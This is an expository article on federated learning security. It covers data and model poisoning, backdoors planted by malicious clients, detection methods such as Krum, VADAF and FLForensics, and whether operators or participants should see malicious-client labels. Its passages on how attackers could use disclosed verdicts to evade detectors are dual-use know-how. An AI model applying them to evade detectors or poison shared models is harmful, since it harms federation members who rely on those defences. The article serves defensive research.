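# Should a federated learning system reveal which clients are malicious?

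## How federated learning works and what can be shown about its clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many devices or organisations, without gathering the data in one place. Each participant (a client) trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters. The operator of the central server combines the updates into a shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) with phones in mind, where the useful data are the photographs people take and the words they type. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, reports that Google has since used the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for personalising Siri, and the bank WeBank for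 rating the credit of small firms.

The gain in privacy makes the system less secure. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) points out that the operator controls neither a client's data nor the update that the client returns. Clients cannot see one another's data or training either, and *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that this gives attackers plenty of opportunity to hide. A client can train on false data or send an update that no honest training would produce, and the operator has little besides the update to judge by.

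An operator can run a detector that marks some clients as malicious. People disagree about who should see those marks. They can help people diagnose an attack, but an attacker among the clients could also use them to shape updates that pass as benign.

### One training round

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a training round into five steps, which the operator repeats until the model is good enough:

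1. The server selects a sample of the available clients. A phone might qualify only while it is charging, idle and on wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current global model and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data and arrives at its own version of the model.
4. The clients send their updates and the server combines them, sometimes without waiting for the slowest.
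5. The server applies the combined update, and the result is the new global model, which goes out to the clients of the next round.

For the combining step McMahan and colleagues proposed federated averaging, a weighted average in which clients with more data count for more. Suppose client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples in the round, and its local training starts from the global model $w_t$ and ends at $w_{t+1}^k$. The new global model is

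$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

where $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ is the client's update. The two forms are equal because the weights add up to one.

For example, a model might have a single parameter, currently at 0.50, and three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples. Their updates are +0.10, +0.04 and +0.02. The weighted sum is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.034, so the parameter moves to 0.534. A real model has millions of parameters, and the server does the same calculation for each.

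If the smallest client instead sends −1.00 in place of +0.10, the weighted sum becomes −0.076 and the parameter falls to 0.424, so a client with a tenth of the data has reversed the direction of learning. Every weighted sum has this weakness. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues restate a 2017 proof that a single client, if it knew the other updates, could make the average equal any value it chose. Robust aggregation methods combine updates in ways that drop outliers or give them less weight. A simple example is taking the median, which for −1.00, +0.02 and +0.04 is +0.02, so the extreme value has little effect.

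How useful it is to identify a malicious client depends on the kind of federation. Avent and colleagues distinguish training across organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them, from training across devices, where the population ranges from a million to ten billion and each round uses perhaps 50 to 5,000. Organisations have names and most take part in every round, so the operator can contact a hospital that looks suspicious or exclude it from later rounds. A phone will probably take part only once in a training task, and the server may have no identifier for it. Averaging updates does not require an identifier, and McMahan and colleagues note that updates could be sent through an anonymising network such as Tor. An operator who did this could still reject an odd update but would not know which client sent it.

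### How clients poison a model

Poisoning means corrupting the global model through false training data or altered updates. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data on the clients it controls, for instance by mislabeling pictures, and local training then runs as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself. Because false data also change the update, Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning. They conjecture that model poisoning is provably stronger, though they knew of no formal result. More clients may be able to carry out data poisoning, since it requires only some influence over what a device collects, whereas altering an update requires control over what the device sends.

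Attackers also differ in their aims. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (September 2026), separates untargeted attacks, which lower the model's overall performance or stop training from converging, from targeted attacks, which damage one task and leave the rest alone. A backdoor is a targeted poisoning attack that makes the model err only on inputs the attacker chooses. In an example from Avent and colleagues, an image classifier learns to label green cars as birds whenever the picture contains a small added mark. In another, from Zhang and colleagues, a self-driving car reads a stop sign with certain stickers on it as a speed limit sign.

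Backdoors are the main reason operators want to look at individual clients. An untargeted attack shows up in the accuracy figures, but a model with a backdoor scores well on ordinary test data. Avent and colleagues warn that even accuracy measured client by client may fail to expose it, so the operator is left with the updates to examine.

### From update to score to label

A detector first gives each update a score, a number that measures how suspicious or trustworthy the update looks. A decision rule then turns the score into a label, "malicious" or "benign". The 17 defences that Zhang and colleagues benchmarked do this in several quite different ways, and some skip part of the process.

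Krum, one of the oldest robust aggregation rules, scores each update by summing its squared distances to the $n - f - 2$ nearest other updates, where $n$ is the number of updates and $f$ is the number of malicious clients the operator prepares for. Suppose five clients send +0.02, +0.03, +0.04, +0.05 and −1.00, and the operator prepares for one malicious client. Each score then uses the two nearest updates. The update +0.03 scores 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002, while −1.00 scores 1.02² + 1.03², or about 2.10. Krum keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. A variant averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

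FLTrust needs a small clean dataset on the server. The server trains on it and compares the direction of each client's update with that of its own update. Each client's score is the cosine of the angle between the two, with negative values set to zero. The server then scales all updates to the same length and weights each one by its score. DnC looks for the direction along which the updates vary most, scores each update by its position along that direction, and drops a preset number of those with the highest scores. A more recent design, *GShield* (2025), statistically models how similar benign updates are to one another and filters out updates that do not fit. It is designed to handle heterogeneous data, where clients' data differ in distribution and so honest updates differ too.

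The choice of detector determines what an operator can disclose. Taking the median of each parameter produces no scores or labels for clients. FLTrust gives each client a graded weight, and only a weight of zero resembles a verdict. DnC removes a preset number of updates in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking, so a "malicious" label means only that a client's update was among the most unusual in that round.

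A fixed threshold has a different weakness. Replace the −1.00 in the Krum example with +0.30, from an honest client whose data happen to be unusual. Its score is about 0.13. An operator who labels everything above 0.01 as malicious will condemn that client, and one who draws the line at 0.5 will clear it, on the same evidence. (Krum itself has no such threshold, but an operator could add one to its scores.)

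### What an operator can disclose, and to whom

Calls for transparency about malicious clients can refer to at least five things, and they give away very different amounts.

Labels give only the detector's verdict on each client. Scores also show how close each client came to the opposite verdict. The decision rule, including its thresholds, lets anyone who also knows the rule's other inputs work out in advance how the detector would treat a given update. For Krum, those inputs are the other clients' updates, which are the fourth item and the most sensitive of the five for privacy. McMahan and colleagues mention a simple text model whose update would reveal exactly which words a user had typed. The fifth item is the published global model, which is easy to overlook because federated learning cannot run without sending it out.

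Different audiences also need different information. Avent and colleagues propose as an ideal that each actor learn nothing beyond what its role requires. By that standard, the operator has a stronger claim than an ordinary participant to labels marking clients as malicious, because the operator has to accept or reject updates, while a client can train without knowing which others the operator distrusts. An outside auditor checking whether the operator excludes clients fairly would need the rule and the scores, but perhaps not the clients' names. The table shows what information each party has in an ordinary system, before the operator discloses anything further.

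| Item | Operator | All participants | Outside auditor | Attacker who controls some clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Yes, if the detector produces them | No | No | Knows which of its own clients are malicious, but not whether the detector caught them |
| Scores | Yes, if the detector computes them | No | No | No |
| Decision rule and thresholds | Yes | Only if public | Only if public | Only if public, though it can guess |
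| Other clients' updates | Yes, unless secure aggregation hides them | No | No | Only those of the clients it controls |
| Global model | Every round | In the rounds they join | The final model, if released | In every round that any of its clients joins |

The last column is separate only for analysis, because an operator cannot send anything to all participants without the attacker receiving it too. The attacker can also pool what its several clients see. Raj P V and colleagues grade attackers' knowledge as null, partial or complete, and observe that an attacker can go from limited to complete knowledge as training goes on.

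The attacker already knows which of its own clients are malicious. It would learn from disclosed labels whether the detector caught them in each round.

In *Visualizing the Shadows*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated a federation of 50 clients in which the server picked 5 per round for 200 rounds. With random selection, each client would take part about 20 times. If the operator announced labels to everyone, an attacker with 5 clients would collect about 100 verdicts on its own updates. If the operator announced scores instead, the attacker would also learn how suspicious each update looked. In a federation of phones that each take part once, an attacker would need about 100 phones to collect as many verdicts.

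Research on attacks has mostly classified attackers by knowledge other than the detector's past verdicts. In their 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues classify 15 attacks by whether the attacker knows the training data, the training process, the benign updates, the other malicious updates and the defence. They have no category for knowing past verdicts, although they list attacks that use feedback among the emerging methods. An attack that succeeds against a known defence therefore does not by itself show how much disclosing the labels would have helped the attacker.

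An attacker can still learn something when the system withholds labels. Any client that receives the next global model can check whether the poisoning worked. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues point out that late in training, when updates change little from round to round, a participant can also estimate the combined contribution of the others fairly well from the published model. The realistic comparison is therefore between an attacker with this indirect, noisy evidence and one with a clear answer about each client.

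### Four positions

Four views of what to do about this recur in the literature:

- Show operators: the people who run the training should see which clients are malicious, on a dashboard for example, because they cannot otherwise diagnose an attack or repair the damage.
- Withhold from participants: clients should not receive labels or scores, because any of them may be the attacker and would learn which of its updates got through.
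- Assume that attackers know the defence: designers should test against a defence-aware attacker, one who knows the defence in whole or part and adapts to it, and should rely only on defences that still hold.
- Hide individual clients even from the operator: the server should learn only the sum of the updates, which secure aggregation makes possible by cryptography, because a single update can expose private data.

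The privacy worry behind the last of these is well founded. A small portion of one client's locally trained model can reveal that client's data, according to the survey *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2022).

A system can show labels to operators and withhold them from participants, so much of the apparent disagreement goes away once the audience is named. The assumption that attackers know the defence mainly concerns the decision rule, and it doesn't settle whether to reveal labels. A defence could survive the publication of its rule and still weaken if every client were told its own label each round. The hard conflict is over what the operator itself can see. Krum, FLTrust and DnC all compare individual updates, which a server can't do if it receives only their sum, unless the cryptography can be extended to do the scoring as well.

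## The case for showing operators which clients are malicious

When a global model gets worse, operators have to work out whether the cause is an attack or a fault, which client it came from, and what to do about it. They can't determine any of this from a falling accuracy curve, so some researchers want them to see which clients caused the drop.

*FedDebug*, by Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, illustrates the problem with a hospital example. A developer trains a model on chest X-rays from many hospitals, and several report a high training loss, meaning that the model makes large errors on their data. Perhaps inexperienced staff at one hospital mislabelled its scans. That hospital's updates would damage the global model, which every hospital receives, so the hospitals reporting high loss may not be the source of the problem. The developer has logs of model weights and response times, but no X-rays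 to test on, because those stay in the hospitals. She could ask the hospitals to test one another's models, but this would use their computing time and might leak patient data, so she ends up guessing which hospital is responsible.

A malicious hospital could produce the same pattern, and so could an honest one whose patients differ from those at other hospitals. A fall in accuracy from 91% to 86% would fit mislabelled scans, an attack or unusual patients, but each calls for a different response. Staff can correct mislabelled scans, and their hospital can stay in the federation. A hospital with unusual patients should also stay, because a model trained without it will probably serve such patients worse. The operator must remove an attacker, then trace and repair the damage from earlier rounds.

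Gill and colleagues write that developers who have no way to single out clients either retrain with subsets of them or hope that later rounds will repair the model. The number of retraining runs grows quickly. In a federation of 20 hospitals, leaving out one at a time takes 20 runs, and leaving out every possible pair takes 190.

Operators also have a contractual reason to identify malicious clients. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 experts in federations of organisations, including hospital staff, bankers and software providers. All said their projects run under legal contracts, which cover matters such as what data a client must supply and the penalties for violations. Such a contract doesn't stop an attack, but it allows the other members to retaliate. An operator can hardly invoke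 a penalty without knowing who sent the malicious update, so identifying the client is useful even if the server has already discarded the update.

The interviews also suggest that attackers are not the main worry at present. Kuo and colleagues found that today's networks rely on honest clients, and that outside simulations it is hard to tell whether heterogeneous data are the cause of a poor model. *FedCare* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes non-malicious failures as more common than attacks and difficult to handle. For most operators, then, a display of suspicious clients would mainly help them find faults, and labelling those clients "malicious" would often be wrong.

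When it works, robust aggregation protects the model by dropping outlying updates without anyone having to look at them. But the operator doesn't find out that a hospital has a labelling problem it could fix in an afternoon, and the system may keep discarding that hospital's updates for the rest of training.

An operator could instead have a tool like FedDebug, built by Gill and colleagues. It records what each client sends and lets the developer step back and forth through past rounds in a simulation while the real training continues. To find a faulty client, it feeds randomly generated images to all the clients' models and compares which neurons respond. It flags a model as possibly faulty if its internal activity differs from the others', and it needs no test data. Across 68 configurations with deliberately introduced faults, FedDebug found the faulty client every time when there was only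 one, and was 90.3% accurate when there were several. However, it detects only that a client's model behaves differently, so the developer still has to judge intent.

### Plots of updates when the labels are known

In *Visualizing the Shadows*, the 50-client simulation mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues built a dashboard that shows what poisoning looks like from the server. The malicious clients used label flipping, which means they relabelled all their training pictures of one class as another. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they relabelled dogs as cats, airplanes as birds, automobiles as trucks and deer as horses. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the swaps included T-shirts to shirts and sneakers to ankle boots. The attackers did not try to disguise the resulting updates.

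Users of the dashboard can set the number of malicious clients, the rounds in which they are active and how often they are available. If 5 of the 50 clients are malicious and the server picks five at random, a round includes 0.5 malicious clients on average. Users can raise the chance that any selected client is malicious to 0.7, which increases the average to 3.5. A tenth of the clients would then supply most of the updates because they are always online.

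The first display plots the global model's F1 score for the two classes involved. F1 combines precision $P$ (of the pictures the model calls trucks, the share that are trucks) with recall $R$ (of the actual trucks, the share the model recognises):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures in each of ten classes, and the model's only mistake is to label 300 automobiles as trucks. Overall accuracy is still 97%, but recall for automobiles is 0.70, which gives an F1 of 0.82, and precision for trucks is 0.77, which gives an F1 of 0.87. An operator who tracks F1 for each class will notice a problem that is easy to miss in the overall accuracy, but can't tell from the F1 curves which clients caused it.

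In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, attacks that began around round 70 of 200 did the most damage. Earlier attacks faded as honest training continued, and very late ones had too few rounds to take hold. Zhang and colleagues had expected late attacks to do the most damage, and the paper's introduction says that they do. The F1 scores of both classes also rose and fell during an attack, which the paper attributes to poisoned data arriving only intermittently. The timing result comes from one type of attack on small pictures, so attacks that begin a third of the way through training may not be the most damaging in other federations. If the pattern does hold, an operator who waits for the finished model before investigating will have missed the rounds in which the most damaging attacks begin.

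The second display addresses the question of who is responsible. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for summarising many numbers with a few. Nobody can plot an update with millions of parameters directly. Like the DnC detector, PCA looks for the direction along which the updates differ most, but it then looks for the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most of what remains, and so on. Formally, if $u_1, \dots, u_m$ are the updates and $\bar{u}$ is their mean, these directions $v_1, v_2, v_3$ are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix

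$$C = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(u_i-\bar{u})(u_i-\bar{u})^{\top}$$

and update $i$ appears in the plot at the coordinates $v_j \cdot (u_i - \bar{u})$ for $j = 1, 2, 3$.

For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, and two honest clients send the updates (0.01, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.01), while two malicious clients send (0.05, 0.06) and (0.06, 0.05). The mean is (0.035, 0.035), and the updates differ most along the diagonal on which both parameters rise together. Measured from the mean along that diagonal, both honest updates lie at −0.028 and both malicious ones at +0.028. This coordinate captures 94% of the variation, so a one-dimensional plot would still separate the pairs clearly.

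However, PCA picks out whatever varies most, whether or not malice causes the variation. With heterogeneous data, that could be the difference between one honest client's pictures and another's.

In the simulation, malicious and benign updates often formed separate groups in the three-dimensional plot. The malicious updates also lay closer together than the benign ones, so a rule that flags the most isolated point could flag an honest client.

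The groups did not separate in two situations. When 5 of the 50 clients were malicious and attacked early in training, the plot showed no clear deviation, and the attack had little effect on the model. When 30 of the 50 were malicious, the groups merged because most updates were poisoned. The paper is unclear about how much harm this second attack did, because it states both that the attack's impact diminishes once the groups combine and that the model's integrity is compromised.

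The two merged plots are a serious problem for an operator, who cannot tell from the plot alone whether it comes from an attack that barely matters or from a federation in which most clients are malicious. The F1 curves might distinguish the two cases if the operator has trustworthy test data to calculate them from.

The simulation's plots also show benign clients as orange dots and malicious ones as blue crosses, labels that no real operator has. They are always right because the researchers decided in advance which clients would attack. Without them, an operator would see five identical markers per round and would have to decide whether they form groups and, if so, which group to distrust. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim, that undisguised label flipping often leaves visible traces in the updates. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that outlier detection based on such plots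 can miss malicious clients, and they recommend following clients over time as well. They report no user study and do not consider what an attacker could do with the same view.

### Systems that have to infer the labels

Meng, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *VADAF*, had already built a system that works out for itself which clients look abnormal. It measures the distance $d_i$ between each client's model and the new global model, and flags the client if

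$$d_i > M + 3\,\mathrm{MAD}, \qquad \mathrm{MAD} = 0.8676 \times \operatorname{median}_i\,|d_i - M|$$

where $M$ is the median distance. The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures how widely the distances typically spread, and a few extreme values hardly affect it. Suppose seven clients lie at distances 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.0. The median is 1.1, the MAD is 0.17 and the cut-off is 1.62, so VADAF flags only the last client. If that client were at 1.5 it would pass. Meng and colleagues mention that an operator could multiply the MAD by 2 instead of 3, and at that setting the cut-off falls to 1.45 and the client at 1.5 fails.

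The rule assumes that few clients are abnormal, because it uses the global model as the standard for what is normal. A federation with 30 attackers among 50 clients would violate that assumption.

VADAF presents the results in four linked views:

- The main view plots accuracy and loss over the whole training run. The operator can zoom in on a round and see each client as a small square, grouped by how many rounds it has taken part in, so that a newcomer whose model is still rough does not look like an attacker.
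- The projection view is a map of one round with the server in the centre. Clients with similar models appear close together, and those the detector has flagged are orange.
- The client view shows one client's history: its amount of data, its accuracy and its loss in each round.
- The model view shows how far the client's parameters differ from the server's and which classes its model confuses.

Meng and colleagues tried the system on three cases, the first without an attack. They divided MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, among 3,383 simulated clients by writer, and the server picked 100 clients per round. In round 94, one client stood out on loss, accuracy and distance. After exploring it and several similar clients, the researchers looked up the original images and found skewed or incomplete digits. The detector had flagged honest clients with poor data. The system's views helped,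 because they showed that these clients' models performed much better than those of the malicious clients in the second case. But the researchers settled the matter by looking at the images, which a real operator cannot do.

In the second case, 5% of the clients altered their models after training. Their accuracy and loss figures looked normal, but the distance rule caught every client that reversed its update or added one of the two larger amounts of random noise. It failed for the two smaller amounts, which caused no obvious damage to the model.

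The third case used CIFAR-10 with 500 clients, of which 25 had poisoned data. Twenty had scrambled some or all of their training labels, three had planted backdoors and two had flipped one class to another. The detector got better at finding the scrambled data and the backdoors as training went on and the honest models grew more alike. It did not detect label flipping, the attack in *Visualizing the Shadows*. Meng and colleagues explain that with heterogeneous data a client may hold only a few pictures of the flipped class, so its update hardly changes. A detector working unaided can therefore miss traces that are easy to see in coloured plots.

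VADAF also has practical limits. It analyses a training run after it ends, using a database of every client's model, and it works only without encryption. Meng and colleagues concede that storing all this on a central server risks leaking private data. They suggest a live system could keep only pictures of how each model differs from the global one.

*Inspecting the Running Process of Horizontal Federated Learning via Visual Analytics* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) presented HFLens, a system that lets users move from the whole training run to a single round and then to a single client. ("Horizontal" means that all clients record the same kinds of information about different people or things.) HFLens points out anomalies and ranks clients by how much they contribute. An operator thinking of excluding an odd client can use the ranking to see what the model might lose, which a "malicious" label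 would not show. Two case studies and favourable comments from experts support the system. Li and colleagues designed it to follow the privacy rules of ordinary federated learning strictly, but those rules still let the server see each client separately.

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious claim in *FACDVis*, which aims to work without assuming that most clients are benign. Their method first uses changes in performance over time to find suspicious clients and rounds, then narrows these down by their behaviour patterns, and finally examines the parameters to identify the type of attack. They report an average identification accuracy of 94% even when more than 80% of the clients are abnormal.

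That average comes from five attacked rounds in one simulated training run on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients of which exactly 80 were abnormal:

| Attacked round | Type of attack | Identification rate | Equivalent number out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Backdoor | 100% | 80 |
| 17 | Noise added to the model | 87.5% | 70 |
| 22 | Label flipping | 87.5% | 70 |
| 27 | Noise added to the data | 100% | 80 |
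| 37 | Noise added to the update | 95% | 76 |

The last column is calculated from the published rates. 87.5% of 100 clients is not a whole number, but 87.5% of 80 is exactly 70, so the figure is most likely the share of abnormal clients that FACDVis found. If so, it leaves out the 20 honest clients. A system that flagged all 100 clients would score 100% on this measure, and the published results do not include the number of honest clients wrongly flagged. The label-flipping results for FACDVis and VADAF are hardly comparable, even though FACDVis's rate looks much better, because Fang and colleagues had 80 abnormal clients to find, while Meng and colleagues had two clients flipping labels among 500.

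Despite that reservation, the result matters because distance from the global model is a poor guide to which clients are malicious once attackers are in the majority. If FACDVis can still identify attackers from how clients behave over many rounds, operators have good reason to keep each client's history. A server that discards individual updates after combining them doesn't have that history.

### Tests with users, and more recent tools

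This case depends on people making better decisions when they see the displays, and few studies have examined whether they do. Meng and colleagues interviewed a professor of machine learning and two doctoral students with experience of federated learning while they used VADAF on the digit data. They found the system useful but thought the detector needed more work before it could cope with real attacks. One wanted to connect the detector to live training so that it would remove abnormal clients automatically, which would leave the operator with little to look at. One objected that privacy requirements make the view of a single client's history unsuitable for real federations.

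Fang and colleagues asked six people to use a display to identify abnormal clients, attacked rounds and types of attack. All six identified the same clients and rounds, but they did much less well at naming the attacks. All six recognised free-riding, in which a client sends updates without doing the training, but only three also recognised a backdoor, and only two named all four types present. The test was small and had no comparison group working without the display. Still, it suggests that finding a suspicious client is easier than understanding what the client did, which operators need to know to choose a remedy.

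FedCare, the tool by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, addresses this difficulty. It combines several methods to judge whether a failure is malicious, estimates the failure's effect on the global model, looks for groups of clients that act alike, and recommends a defence. A press release, Frontiers Journals' *FedCare* (2026), reports that in both case studies the model trained faster and became more accurate with FedCare than without it. The release also calls the tool more reliable and trustworthy than fully automatic methods, but the comparison does not establish that, because an automatic filter might have produced the same gains. Measuring the operator's contribution would require comparing FedCare with a version that applies its recommendations automatically.

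*Federated Learning Playground* (2026) is a browser-based simulator that plots how often clients take part, how their data differ, and the highest, average and lowest loss among them. Such a display can alert an operator to a widening gap between clients without labelling any of them malicious. *Extending FAIR Principles with Observability for Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2026) describes a prototype dashboard on which operators can change the weight given to different kinds of evidence, such as evidence about a participant's data or infrastructure, and immediately see the effect on each participant's trust score and the resulting decisions. Operators can therefore see how much a score depends on the weights, but they could also adjust the weights until a participant they dislike fails. The prototype ran two participants on one machine with synthetic data catalogues, so it shows that the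 design works but little about how people would use it.

There is no known published test of these labels with people who run a live federation, though one may exist. A convincing test would give working operators the same incidents with and without the labels. It would measure how often they found the right client, how long they took, how many honest clients they excluded and whether they chose a suitable remedy. Some of the labels should be wrong, because detectors sometimes flag honest clients, and an operator who trusts the labels too readily could do worse than one who sees only the accuracy curve.

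### When the operator is also a client

The argument for showing labels to operators is easiest to accept when the operator is a separate body that contributes no training data. Every deployment that Kuo and colleagues heard about had one trusted coordinator, which combined the updates and monitored the system, but in most cases this coordinator was also a client and led the consortium. In larger networks, a core group of the more experienced organisations made the decisions.

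In such a federation, a hospital or bank that coordinates the training would see which of its partners, or competitors, had sent suspicious updates. An attacker who had compromised the coordinator's systems would see the same information. The prototype in *Extending FAIR Principles with Observability for Trustworthy Federated Learning* is designed to give each participant its own dashboard, and participant A's displays scores for participant B's data. A federation could reduce the problem by having an outside company do the monitoring, and some of the platform providers that Kuo and colleagues interviewed already take on part of the coordinator's work. Otherwise, the federation would have to decide which of the coordinator's staff may see the labels, and keep them apart from those who prepare the coordinator's own updates.

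## Tracing malicious clients after an attack and repairing the model

A display of suspicious clients can expose an attack only if the malicious updates look unusual. Otherwise the first evidence of a backdoor may be a mistake by the finished model, such as when a car reads a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The operator then needs to know which clients planted the backdoor, in order to keep them out of the next model, undo the effect of their updates on this one, and hold them responsible if there is a contract.

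A list of suspects can be reliable enough for repairing a model but not for accusing a client, because mistakes in repair do less harm. Wrongly dropping an honest hospital's updates makes the model slightly less accurate, whereas wrongly expelling the hospital or claiming damages from it is a serious injustice.

### Backdoored updates that look normal

In *Never Too Late*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) argue for tracing malicious clients after training because some backdoored updates are hard to spot during it. They simulated 100 clients learning to read handwritten digits, with ten taking part in each round. Three clients planted a backdoor while trying to avoid detection. The backdoor eventually worked on about 94% of inputs carrying the attackers' mark, and accuracy on ordinary digits stayed stable.

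Zeng and colleagues then compared each client's model with the latest global model using cosine similarity, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. When all clients had similar data, honest models averaged 0.978 and backdoored ones 0.951. With heterogeneous data, the averages were 0.746 and 0.727, a gap of 0.019. Heterogeneity alone lowered the honest average by 0.23, about 12 times that gap. Any cut-off strict enough to flag these attackers would also flag many honest clients.

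Two existing tools did no better. FedCav, which has clients report their loss on the latest global model, raised no alarm in any of the five attacked rounds. An HFLens-style map of the clients' models showed malicious and honest models mixed together. But this was a single small attack with at most 15 backdoored updates, so it shows that these tools can fail, but not whether a better one would have succeeded.

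After the model is released, the operator may obtain an input that triggers the backdoor. An investigator can then look for what made the model fail on that input, rather than for anything odd, as a detector must during training. Zeng and colleagues run the input through the global model from every past round and compare each output with the final model's. A sudden jump towards the final wrong answer suggests that someone strengthened the backdoor in that round. They then check which clients took part in several of the suspicious rounds.

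The counting method relies on an assumption by Zeng and colleagues that an attacker has at least a 50% chance of being present in an attacked round, while an honest client has at most a 10% chance. An attacker is then at least 25 times as likely as an honest client to be present in two such rounds. But if 3 of 100 clients are attackers, a suspect who was present in both could still be slightly more likely to be honest than guilty.

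The method was modestly accurate. In the digit test with three attackers, it found 83% of the attackers, and 69% of the clients it named were malicious. In the worst of 16 settings, with ten attackers, it found 41% of the attackers, and only 46% of the clients it named were malicious.

### How FLForensics traces a mistake back to clients

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results from a method called FLForensics. It also starts from one misclassified input, but it examines how each client's updates affected the model's answer.

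During training, the server saves the global model and the updates it received, by default in every tenth round. An investigation begins when a user or an automatic check finds an input $x$ to which the released model gives the attacker's chosen label $y$. (Here $y$ is a class such as "speed limit sign", and has nothing to do with labelling a client malicious.)

FLForensics measures the mistake with the cross-entropy loss $\ell(x, y; w)$, which is small when model $w$ confidently assigns $y$ to $x$. Because $y$ is the wrong answer, a falling loss means that the backdoor is taking hold. For a small change in the model, the change in loss is roughly the gradient of the loss multiplied by the change in the parameters. Summed over all $R$ rounds, this gives

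$$\ell(x,y;w_0) - \ell(x,y;w_R) \approx -\sum_{t} \nabla \ell(x,y;w_t)^{\top}(w_{t+1}-w_t)$$

To work out the contribution of client $i$, FLForensics replaces the actual change in each round with the change that would have followed if the server had used only that client's update $g_t^{(i)}$. The result is the client's influence score:

$$s_i = -\sum_{t \in \Omega,\; i \in C_t} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x,y;w_t)^{\top} g_t^{(i)}$$

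where $\Omega$ is the set of saved rounds, $C_t$ the clients that took part in round $t$, and $\alpha_t$ the server's learning rate. Suppose that a model has two parameters, the gradient in one saved round is (−2, 1) and the learning rate is 1. A client that sent (0.3, −0.1) adds 0.7 to its score, because its update made the wrong answer more likely. A client that sent (0.1, 0.3) loses 0.1.

An honest client can also have a high score. If $y$ is "speed limit sign", a client whose photographs mostly show speed limit signs will push the model towards that answer for almost any picture. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, $s'_i$, in the same way from an input without the attacker's mark, such as random noise. Honest clients with many examples of $y$ score high on both inputs, while malicious clients score high mainly on the input with the mark.

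The HDBSCAN algorithm, which does not require the number of groups to be set in advance, then groups clients with similar pairs of scores. Groups whose average $s$ is positive are suspects. FLForensics calculates the ratio of total $s'$ to total $s$ for all suspects together and for each suspect group, and labels a group malicious if its ratio is no higher than the overall one.

For example, 20 malicious clients might average 6 on $s$ and 1 on $s'$, while ten honest clients with many speed limit signs average 4 on $s$ and 6 on $s'$, and the other 70 have negative scores. The overall ratio is (20 + 60) / (120 + 40) = 0.5. The malicious group has a ratio of 0.17 and the honest group 1.5, so FLForensics correctly picks the malicious group.

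Whenever there is a suspect group, this rule labels at least one client malicious, even if the model made an ordinary mistake. This happens because the overall ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group always falls at or below it. Jia and colleagues propose first checking whether $s'$ and $s$ are fairly similar in every suspect group. If they are, the mistake is probably not a backdoor. The check correctly classified 48 of 50 backdoored inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary mistakes.

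### What Jia and colleagues proved and measured

The formal guarantee for FLForensics concerns the scores. It assumes that in every saved round a malicious client's update would leave the loss on the backdoored input no higher than an honest client's would, and the loss on the ordinary input no lower. It further assumes that the loss changes linearly near the current model, that every client takes part in every saved round, and that the ordinary input is a real example of $y$. For any malicious client $i$ and honest client $j$, it then follows that

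$$s'_i - s_i \le s'_j - s_j$$

The proof uses linearity to turn each assumption about losses into an inequality between products of gradients and updates, then adds these up over the saved rounds to get the scores.

The guarantee is weaker than it may look, because it allows the two sides to be equal and does not show that the grouping step will separate the clients. It depends mostly on the assumption that attackers advance the backdoor in every saved round. Jia and colleagues accept that their assumptions may fail in practice. Their experiments also depart from the theorem by using random noise as the ordinary input and rescaling all updates to the same length.

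The case for FLForensics therefore rests on the experiments. Jia and colleagues ran three targeted attacks on each of five datasets, with heterogeneous data and 20% of the clients malicious. FLForensics labelled every client correctly in 11 of the 15 tests. Its highest false-positive rate was 3.8%, or 3 of 80 honest clients, and its worst misses were 1 of 8 malicious clients in one test and 2 of 20 in another. Without the second score, it would have wrongly flagged 10 of the 80 honest clients in two of the three CIFAR-10 tests.

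Jia and colleagues tested the same attacks on FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round during training. On the digits, it labelled 96% of clients correctly under one attack. Under another, it labelled every honest client malicious and every malicious client honest, and it did the same on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. It had separated the two groups perfectly but swapped their labels. An operator looking at an uncoloured plot could make the same mistake.

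Robust aggregation was not always a substitute for tracing. On CIFAR-10, one backdoor still worked on 64% to 95% of its target inputs under four robust aggregation methods. But on the digit dataset, the same methods limited a backdoor of that type to at most 1.3% of its target inputs, which would have left little to trace.

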